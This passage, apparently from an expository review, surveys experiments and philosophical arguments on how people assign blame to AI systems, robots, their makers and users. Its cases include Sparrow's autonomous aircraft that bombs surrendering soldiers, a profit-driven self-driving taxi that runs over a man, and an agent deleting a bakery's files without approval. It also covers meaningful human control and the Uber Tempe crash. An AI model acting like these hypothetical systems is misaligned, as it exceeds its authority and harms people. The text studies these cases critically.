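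Longin and colleagues then told 194 other people the same story with a warning system that did not use AI. These participants did not hold the system more responsible when it was on, or the driver significantly less responsible. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility with a system only when it runs on AI.

That holds up well for the system but poorly for the driver. With the plain warning, the driver's rating still fell by 17 points (95% interval about 6 to 29), although the drop was not significant in Longin and colleagues' main statistical model. The difference between a drop of 28 and a drop of 17 is small and comes from two separate groups of participants, and nobody tested it directly. Much of the drop in the driver's rating may come from having any warning system at all. The driver was also the system's user, and Longin and colleagues asked nothing about the company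 that made the assistant.

Descriptions can also change how the outcome affects blame. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments on the side-effect effect, people's tendency to call a foreseen bad side effect intentional more readily than a foreseen good one. In the experiments, a robot's or a human's action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not rate the bad ones as more intentional. For humans, ratings of both responsibility and intentionality were higher when the consequences were bad.

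When O'Reilly and colleagues removed the mental language and reworded the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. Participants now saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and gave more praise for them, whether the actor was a robot or a human. O'Reilly and colleagues suspect that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind. This is some of the most direct evidence that mental language affects judgments of robots, but they changed the question along with the stories, so the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal for humans suggests that the language affects how people read a story about anyone.

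### What the robot knew

Criminal law often requires a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. One such state is recklessness, which means knowing that an act carries a substantial risk and doing it anyway. People don't call a simple machine like a toaster reckless when it starts a fire. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart studied when people start to call a machine reckless, using a story about a farming company, Shill & Co., and Jarvis, the AI-driven robot that manages its potato fields.

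In every version, Jarvis is aware of a 20% probability that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater and uses it anyway. What varies is how much Jarvis understands:

- The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health.
- A more capable Jarvis has those concepts too, can hold a conversation and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.
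- The most capable Jarvis also has something like emotions, which it learned by associating, for instance, distress with a low battery.

The 347 participants rated the simplest robot as much less reckless than the other two and blamed it much less. Artificial emotions did not raise either rating, which is another sign that feelings matter less to blame than understanding does. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people begin to blame a machine once it has theory of mind. Their study doesn't quite show this, because the more capable robot also gained language and concepts of pollution and health, and knowing what pollution is could be enough for people to blame it.

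Participants thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong for all three robots. They called the act wrong while withholding blame from the robot that did it, which is consistent with the Path Model of Blame because the model treats wrongness and blame as separate judgments.

Kneer and Stuart also asked about Shill & Co., the company that put the robot Jarvis in charge. Participants judged the company less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when Jarvis was more capable. They also blamed the company less, but the difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), and the effect was about an eighth the size of the effect on blame for the robot. The results are therefore less clear than the paper's conclusion that people blame a company less when its robot is more sophisticated.

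It is also doubtful that the company passed its blame on to the robot. Participants rated how much blame Shill & Co. deserved "for having Jarvis manage the fields". Leaving farmland near people's homes to a robot with no concept of human health is a worse decision than leaving it to a robot that has one, just as hiring an untrained pest controller is worse than hiring a trained one. A company that made the better choice may deserve a little less blame even if nobody blames the robot at all.

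In a related experiment, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied which kind of agent held a given state of mind. The 513 participants read about Jarvis, described as an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, who either knew or did not know that a fertiliser pollutes groundwater. Then either a dry season made many people seriously ill, or a rainy one diluted the fertiliser until it was harmless.

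Knowledge made by far the largest difference, for the robot as well as for the person and the company. Participants who read that the robot knew about the pollution mostly agreed that it did. They might have meant this loosely, as when people say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, so Stuart and Kneer also offered "knew" in quotation marks, "had information" and "was aware" as milder wordings. Participants did not prefer these for the robot any more than for the human. However, they may have agreed that the robot knew because the story had stated it as a fact.

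Stuart and Kneer did not expect the robot to get less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm. The human and the company tended to get more blame when the outcome was worse, and both got more than the robot when people fell ill. Longin and colleagues found something similar. Their AI assistant got much more credit for helping to avoid a crash than responsibility for not preventing one, a difference of 86 points.

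Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once people are hurt, readers look for a human who is really responsible. On this view, readers are trying to avoid a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can justly answer for it. If that is right, people blame a robot when little is at stake but withdraw that blame when someone has to answer for a serious harm. The explanation is untested, because the experiment did not include a rating for the humans behind the robot, whose blame should have gone up if the explanation is correct.

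### Whether the company gets off more lightly

In December 2020, Stanford Medical Center drew up its first list of people to receive Covid-19 vaccines. The list included some administrators and people working from home, but only seven of the more than 1,300 resident physicians, who worked on the front line. Hospital leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo used the episode as one of several real incidents in three studies of scapegoating, meaning that one party's blame falls as another's rises.

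Most of the experiments above left out the developer. Joo included the programmer, the company and the government, and first looked at whether people who saw more of a mind in an AI also blamed it more. They did. The 180 participants divided 100% of the responsibility for each incident, and on average the AI got only 7.8%, against 40.5% for the programmer, 34.8% for the company and 16.9% for the government. Each additional point of perceived mind went with 3.8 percentage points more for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. (Among the mock jurors of Nguyen and colleagues the link between mind and blame was weak.)

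That is only a correlation, so Joo ran two experiments to test whether making an AI sound like a person changes who gets the blame. In one, the AI that compiled the vaccine list was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking, coffee and *Star Wars* and has a dog. The AI in a second story, which censored important news, was also described as a person. The 163 participants rated each party separately. In the other experiment, a video platform's AI showed violent clips to a 3-year-old, and some of the 101 participants read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the blame among the parties, which now included the team that managed the AI.

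| Party | Separate rating (1–7), plain AI | Separate rating (1–7), AI as a person | Share, plain AI | Share, AI as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Team managing the AI | not asked | not asked | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

When people rated each party's blame separately, making the AI sound like a person raised its blame and did not lower anyone else's. The company's rating rose slightly, but not significantly. When people divided the blame among the parties, the AI's share rose and the company's fell by about 6 points.

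Some of the company's drop in blame follows from the scale. But if the AI's extra 4.4 points had come from the other parties in proportion to their blame, the company would have lost only about 1.4. So participants may really have moved some blame away from the company, and some of it apparently went to the programmer. The evidence for this is thin. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Even so, the results were only just significant, with p = 0.04 for the AI and p = 0.045 for the company. An ordinary two-tailed test would roughly double both figures, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

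Joo warns that the results depend on how participants report blame. The company received more than twice as much blame as the AI, even when the AI had a name and a guitar.

Joo's separate ratings, together with the results for the safety manager, the officer and the operator in Dawtry and Callan's experiments, suggest that people who see a mind in a machine mostly blame the machine without blaming the humans any less. The main exception is Longin's driver, who used the system but was not accountable for it. Courtrooms are different because juries divide fault into shares. If a jury could assign a share to the AI itself, a human-sounding AI might well reduce the company's share even if no juror thought better of the company's conduct.

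### Explaining the AI's decision

Engineers and regulators often recommend explainable AI, which gives people some insight into how a system reaches its decisions. One argument is that explanations keep humans responsible. If users can see why a system recommended something, they can catch its mistakes and have less excuse for following it blindly.

The mushroom studies by Mara and colleagues tested part of this argument. The app's explanations highlighted the regions of a photograph that had counted most in its decision and showed similar images for comparison. Participants who saw these explanations blamed the AI slightly less for the poisoned friend, but they did not blame themselves significantly more (5.53 out of 7, against 5.34 without explanations). So the results did not clearly show the shift in blame from the AI to the user that the argument predicts.

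The effect on the AI disappeared in the follow-up study, which tested three kinds of explanation separately. Participants who saw similar images blamed themselves somewhat more (4.95 versus 4.61), as the argument predicts, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, studied AI systems that make important decisions about people. They ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total, one of which tested explanations. It found that simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. When a system gave a clearly discriminatory reason, such as the person's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more but did not blame the AI more.

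An explanation in itself probably has little or no effect on blame, given the result from Lima and colleagues and the fact that the reduction in the first mushroom study was small and did not reappear. The mushroom pickers also imagined that they had fed the mushroom to a friend themselves, while Lima's participants judged other people's decisions. An explanation can still provide evidence against someone. In the bakery case, a log showing that the storage company had told the agent to delete without asking would probably change how much people blamed the company, but a log showing that the agent had ranked files by how rarely anyone opened them would probably not change how much they blamed the agent.

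Lima and colleagues found that how much people blamed an AI depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. People who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, and the others did not blame it. An average blame rating of 3 out of 7 for an AI may therefore match very few people's answers if one group answers 1 and another answers 5. The harm a decision caused mainly affected how much people blamed users, and its unfairness mainly affected how much they blamed developers. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI.

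### Pre-programmed, self-taught or determined

Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps often focus on systems that learn. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that the makers of such a system may be unable to predict or control what it does, so holding them responsible would be unjust. If ordinary people share this worry, they should blame a self-taught robot more than a pre-programmed one, or blame its makers less.

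In both of their experiments, Nahmias and colleagues varied whether the robots had learned from experience, for example by picking up new languages from the people they met, or had been fully programmed from the start. This made no detectable difference to ratings of free will or moral responsibility, or to any other rating. They suggest that people may picture all robots as fully programmed and that a few sentences can't change this. However, the robots hadn't harmed anyone, so readers had no reason to blame them and therefore no reason to care where their habits came from.

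A robot that learns can be just as determined as one that doesn't, so pre-programming is not the same as determinism. Of the researchers cited here who studied machines, only Björnsson and Shepherd varied determinism itself, and their participants held the deterministic humanoid less responsible. In earlier work on conscious and non-conscious action, Shepherd varied determinism and consciousness in one experiment. Both affected judgments of free will, and consciousness had the larger effect.

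Applying the experiments on human wrongdoers to AI is therefore still mostly an inference, though it has some support. Readers excused the Ertans when neuroscientists explained their decisions without mentioning thoughts or plans, and readers of Kneer and Stuart's story largely excused the robot that had no concept of human health. In both cases, blame dropped when the description left out something a person would need to act for better reasons.

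The size of the effect is much less certain. Replacing "machine" with "autonomous robot" shifted blame by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale, while the Ertan descriptions changed most readers' answers. Calling something a machine doesn't deny that it has plans, while the Ertan neuroscientists came close to denying it. A fairer comparison would give readers two accounts of the same harmful act by an AI with the same abilities, one describing what it believed and wanted and the other describing its code and circuits. It would ask about the developer and deployer as well as the AI.

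## A military drone that kills surrendering soldiers

The experiments on robots measured whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns and decides for itself, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what it does. In the best-known example, from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), an aircraft flown by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not mistaken the target or its orders. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or the fear the bombing will spread, but they don't justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the aircraft itself should stand trial instead.

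He concludes that once the aircraft is autonomous enough, it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce the argument to two premises:

1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. In some situations, no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible for what the system does either.

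### Not enough control

The second premise relies on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, which gives the user control over it and therefore responsibility for it. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they alone are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

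Machines that learn after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a set of elevators that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer didn't write the rule that caused the delay and couldn't have predicted it. Better engineering wouldn't remove such errors, because the system learns by trying things, and some of them fail. Experts can't always check every decision either. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas, where it is needed because there is no senior pathologist, so nobody there can check its diagnoses.

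Sparrow argues that the aircraft's programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts the risk. An autonomous system will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

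The officer is a more plausible person to blame, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow replies that a shell doesn't choose its target, and that if the aircraft chooses its own, the officer's order influences what happens but doesn't determine it.

This is the weakest step in the argument. It shows at most that the officer isn't responsible for the bombing in the way a human pilot would be. The officer still chose to send an aircraft that might do such a thing, and if he knew the risk was substantial, he was reckless. The responsibility gap is clearest when he had good grounds for trusting the aircraft, for instance because it had flown thousands of missions lawfully. But then the deaths look more like an accident, and Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons whose nature makes such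 cases typical.

For the first premise, Sparrow argues that whoever is responsible for a wrong must be punishable, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally, so that people would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a person in the moral sense, and sending it to die would be as bad as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

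He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects machines to remain in a similar position for the foreseeable future. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. He doesn't apply this conclusion to the weapons that existed in 2007, which he thought were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray.

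### The wish to punish someone

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), moved the discussion from war to everyday robots and from what is just to what people want. He thinks the law can solve the problem of compensation fairly easily, since strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund can pay a victim even if nobody was at fault.

Punishment is harder to justify. Retributivists think people should be punished because they deserve it and in proportion to their guilt. Danaher takes this to require at least recklessness or gross negligence, and engineers are guilty of neither when their robot learns to do something they couldn't foresee. If they are partly at fault, the blame is small and shared among a large team.

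People still want someone punished. Danaher cites evidence that every human society punishes, that people in experiments will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and that they base the punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. A retribution gap arises when people want someone punished but no one is a fitting target.

A retributivist could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is nothing to worry about. Danaher accepts this as far as desert goes. What worries him is how people will act on a wish that they can't properly satisfy:

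- They may blame an innocent human, such as a programmer who took every reasonable precaution.
- They may blame the machine and let off a human who was careless. Manufacturers could encourage this, since some earlier experiments found that people held robots more responsible when the robots looked more human or explained themselves less.
- They may lose trust in courts that find nobody guilty, and take revenge themselves.

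One proposed solution is to treat the managers of robot companies like military commanders, who are held responsible for their troops' crimes. Danaher's main objection draws on the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' war crimes in the Philippines even though communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A rule that strict could punish managers who don't deserve it, while a more relaxed rule could leave the gap open. He also worries that the rule would slow the development of useful robots and be hard to apply to loose networks of developers with no one in charge.

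### Two pilots and a general

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's thought experiment into a vignette experiment. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. In the story, two countries are at war, and General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the rest.

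Participants rated on a 7-point scale how wrong the bombing was. They then rated how causally responsible and how morally responsible the pilot and the general each were. Asking about cause first was meant to stop them from mixing up the two kinds of responsibility.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of both differences as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 usually counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

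| Country | Participants | Human pilot rated above AI pilot (*d*) | General rated higher with AI pilot than with human pilot (*d*) | AI pilot's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Above the midpoint |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Not clearly different from the midpoint |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 | Above the midpoint |

The effect of swapping the human pilot for the AI did not differ significantly between countries, so the differences in *d* may be due to chance. The ratings themselves showed small but statistically significant differences between countries.

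Across the three countries combined, participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility significantly above the midpoint of the scale, contrary to Sparrow's claim that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

In the United States and Germany, the general's responsibility rating was clearly above the midpoint when he had sent the AI but not when he had sent Woods. In Japan, it was above the midpoint in both cases. Participants rated even the general who had sent the AI as less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the all-human team and the team with the AI pilot.

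The higher rating for the general fits Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look for a responsible human when a machine does serious harm. But participants may have thought that sending an armed AI was a worse decision than sending an experienced pilot. Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. This is true only if the general is compared with the human pilot, because participants held the general more responsible when he commanded an AI.

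The experiment is weaker evidence for a retribution gap than it first appears. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted anyone punished, and a person can call a pilot "responsible" without wanting punishment. The story also left out EMEX2's developers, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have assigned them some of the blame. The AI pilot's rating may also depend on the story. Dawtry and Callan's armed robot, which shot a girl in unclear circumstances, got average blame ratings below the midpoint. EMEX2 was described as making its own decisions, and nothing in the story suggested an accident.

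### What the philosophers can make of it

A survey can't settle whether blame is deserved, but philosophers disagree about how much its results matter. Oimann and Tollon say in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that a key question in the debate is the role of reactive attitudes, such as the resentment and gratitude Strawson wrote about. If being responsible is partly a matter of how people respond to one another, their responses are some evidence about who is responsible. If it depends only on control, the ratings may just show that people are unfair.

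Matthias and Sparrow would have to take the second view. On their account, the participants held the general more responsible in the case where he had less control over what happened. Sparrow had predicted this injustice, since he thought blaming the officer was the only practical option and would punish officers for things they couldn't control.

Other philosophers, such as Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that technology creates a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard as arguing that either responsibility traces back to some human, who can then be held responsible, or it doesn't, and the demand to blame someone is misplaced. Calling that demand misplaced is unlikely to satisfy Sparrow, who thinks that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. It also makes the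 participants' answers look like a widespread mistake, because they assigned plenty of responsibility.

Köhler and colleagues argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. On this view, a general who sends out a weapon without knowing how it treats prisoners is at fault in an ordinary way, and the view would predict his higher rating. Kneer and Christen also count Himmelreich and Königs among the sceptics about such gaps. The AI pilot's rating is harder for all of them to accommodate. If the fault lies with humans, participants misplaced some of their blame by assigning it to the AI, and a careless general could benefit from that mistake. There is no sign that this general did, but the experiment didn't test whether blaming the AI made people more lenient towards him.

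Sven Nyholm compares humans who use autonomous machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their subordinates do even when they don't directly control it. This comparison fits the general's ratings well. It may also explain why he got less responsibility when he sent Woods, since a human subordinate can bear the blame himself. It fits less well with the finding that the general who sent the AI got less responsibility than a human pilot. If the general is the only person who can answer for the bombing, one might expect him to get all the responsibility Woods would have had.

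Some philosophers accept that gaps exist but think they can be worth having. Kneer and Christen mention Simpson and Müller, who argue that in some areas the benefits of autonomous systems outweigh the problem. Danaher argued in 2022 that some gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever happens, and has to live with the choice. Handing the choice to a machine could remove some of that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is to blame for the result. Kneer and Christen's participants did not accept that, but their case is a poor test of Danaher's view because it involved no tragic choice. The general's aircraft did not have to drop the bomb.

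The remaining reply rejects the first premise. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some AI systems can themselves be blameworthy in what philosophers call the attributability sense. Someone is blameworthy in this sense if their conduct shows something bad about them, such as cruelty, that makes disapproval fitting. This doesn't imply that they deserve punishment or owe anyone an explanation.

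Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxi drivers who care only about profit. Travis, a human, finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, detects a man in the same situation, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is too. They define indifference as a lack of desire for what is right or good. But a landmine also lacks that desire, and nobody thinks it is ruthless. The argument therefore depends on Tesber literally having desires, which Danaher and many others doubt.

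If Altehenger and colleagues are right, participants who held EMEX2 morally responsible may not have been mistaken. Kneer and Christen treat those answers as misplaced blame because philosophers broadly agree that blaming AI systems makes no sense. But a participant could have meant only that the bombing was ruthless and that the ruthlessness was the AI's own. The question about moral responsibility can't distinguish that judgment from the belief that EMEX2 deserves to suffer. Asking participants how angry they were at EMEX2, or what should happen to it, might have distinguished the two.

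### Keeping humans in control

If responsibility gaps come from a lack of control, designers could try to prevent them by leaving humans enough control. This is the idea of meaningful human control, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) traces to debates about autonomous weapons.

The simplest versions specify the human's place in the "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the system can't act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but someone watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once it is running. In the bakery case, the agent could ask the bookkeeper to approve each deletion, let the bookkeeper watch and press stop, or just delete the files.

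Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee human control. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people may not understand the system, may not be able to monitor every step, may be too slow, or may trust the machine too much to overrule it. In 2007, Sparrow expected air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and enemies to attack the communication links that oversight depends on. He thought that once one country gave up human oversight, others would have a strong incentive to follow. He also pointed out that a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on an AI to tell friend from foe.

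Close human supervision takes away much of what makes an autonomous system useful. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it seemingly paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet control requirements. Perhaps partly for this reason, human control need not mean that someone is watching at the moment of attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports growing agreement in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons that people can also exercise their judgment before a weapon is deployed.

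Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions that don't depend on a human being in the loop. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that the relevant humans would consider morally decisive. Tracing requires its behaviour to be traceable to at least one human who understands what it can do, where it fails and what effects it is likely to have. Sparrow's aircraft fails the first condition because it registers the surrender and bombs the soldiers anyway. Whether it meets the second depends on how well someone like General Smith understood it.

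Researchers have only recently begun to study whether ordinary people's blame follows these arrangements. Bauer (2026), in *Autonomous Systems, Moral Responsibility and Control Architectures*, announced a March 2026 talk by Kneer with new data on whether tight control can prevent responsibility gaps, but gave no results. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes two experiments with 780 participants in total. In the experiments' scenario, a hospital's AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

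The first experiment, with 260 participants, varied only the nurse's place in the loop, which made no real difference to the AI's rating. The nurse, the IT staff and the board each got very similar ratings whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed all three ratings, the nurse's most (*d* above 1.39, compared with above 0.73 for the IT staff and the board). The Path Model of Blame would predict a large change for the nurse, because a nurse who is out of the loop can't intervene to prevent the death.

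People assign about as much responsibility to a person who only watches a system as to one who has to approve each decision. That seems harsh if watchers often lack the time or understanding to step in. It is also a problem for regulators who treat the difference between the two roles as important.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff who designed it and to the board. The abstract calls this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, which is small by the usual standards. Ratings for the AI and for the nurse who had to work with it didn't detectably change.

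## Crashes of self-driving and driver-assist cars

Like the nurse who only watched the triage system, drivers of partly automated cars have to monitor a machine, but at speeds where looking away for a few seconds can kill someone.

In a car with shared control, a human and a machine both act as drivers. One steers, brakes and accelerates, while the other monitors and can override. With Toyota's Guardian system, the human drives and the machine can step in. With Tesla's Autopilot, the machine does most of the driving, and the human has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

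### One error or two

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) studied whom people blame in stories where a car kills a pedestrian. Each car has a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who is there to correct mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver makes an error. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both make an error.

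Participants rated each driver separately, from 0 to 100, on blame and on how much that driver had caused the death. Awad and colleagues analysed the two ratings together. They also pooled answers about the car with answers about the company that designed it, so their results for the "machine" partly reflect judgments of the company.

After a bad intervention, the driver who had made the error received about 64 points more blame than the one who hadn't, and whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine.

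The gap seems to come from people blaming the machine less when there is a human in the car. Participants gave the machine 68 points of blame when both drivers were machines, 57 when a human was the secondary driver, and 53 when a human was the primary driver. The machine behaved the same way in all these stories, and because participants rated the drivers separately, they could blame the human without lowering the machine's rating.

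Awad and colleagues repeated the comparison four times, and the human got more blame each time, but the gap varied a lot.

| Study | Participants analysed | Material | Extra points for the human when both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas with one or five pedestrians at risk | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation newspaper articles | 10.7 |
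| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

Study 5 is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and in it the human and the machine both got between 65 and 70 points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003) but very small.

Awad and colleagues expected juries to go easy on carmakers when both the human and the machine driver err, and suggested that regulators might have to set the safety standards instead. They cited as precedent the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on driver error and manufacturers had little reason to build cars that protected their occupants. The 2.6-point gap is weak evidence for a prediction about juries. The machine's blame falls by more than that when a human shares the driving, but they showed this only in their first two studies.

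### When the automated car gets more blame

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) got what looks like the opposite result. They told people about drivers whose mistakes led to crashes, and described the driver as either a human or an automated car. Some situations were simple, some complex, and some novel, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. In both studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the automated car more than the human for the same mistake.

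Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed a machine driver more than a human one in both novel and complex situations, while the result for simple situations was inconclusive. They had expected people to make allowances for each kind of driver, since split-second decisions are harder for humans and unfamiliar situations are harder for machines. People did blame drivers less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame on a 100-point scale was about 73 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones.

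Participants thought a mistake was more likely when the machine was driving, so higher expectations don't seem to explain why people blame the machine more. People may still hold machines to a higher standard, as they might with a new kind of medicine, but Franklin and colleagues had no data to test this.

In a study of cars that a human supervises, Liu and Du (2022) found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*.

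*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. The studies used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently, and either could break or follow a norm. Whoever broke the norm got more blame, whether human or machine. In the third study, blaming one more also meant blaming the other less, again regardless of which was the human.

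| Study | Whom participants judged | What went wrong | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine sharing one car | One of them erred | Whoever erred |
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine sharing one car | Both erred | The human |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, human or machine | That driver erred | The machine |
| Liu and Du | Driver, automation and manufacturer | A supervised car crashed | Automation and manufacturer |
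| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine acting independently | A norm was broken | Whoever broke it |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the Franklin studies had only one driver to blame, while the machine in the Awad stories was blamed less only when a human shared the driving. People can blame a machine driving alone more than a human driving alone, yet blame the machine less than the human when both make mistakes. That would fit Stuart and Kneer's suggestion that people look for a responsible human once someone is hurt.

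Blame probably also depends on the relationship between the human and the machine. Two independent agents each answer for their own conduct, but a person in a partly self-driving car seems to be in charge of it even when the car is steering, and so may get some blame for the car's failure as well as their own. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by describing the same two errors to people and varying only whether the human was supposed to supervise.

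Liu and Du's result is harder to explain because their cars were of the same general kind as Awad's. The difference could be due to who made the error. If the automation alone caused the crash, Awad's participants would have blamed it more too.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. Awad and colleagues, writing before the investigation ended, described the crash as a missed intervention in which neither the car nor the driver noticed Herzberg in time.

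The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time the label changed. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software recognised that a collision was coming, it waited one second before acting, a delay the engineers had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

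That left Vasquez as the last safeguard. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, if she had been watching the road.

In November 2019 the board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, most of which concerned Uber. The company had assessed the risks badly, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its drivers. The board also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

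Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

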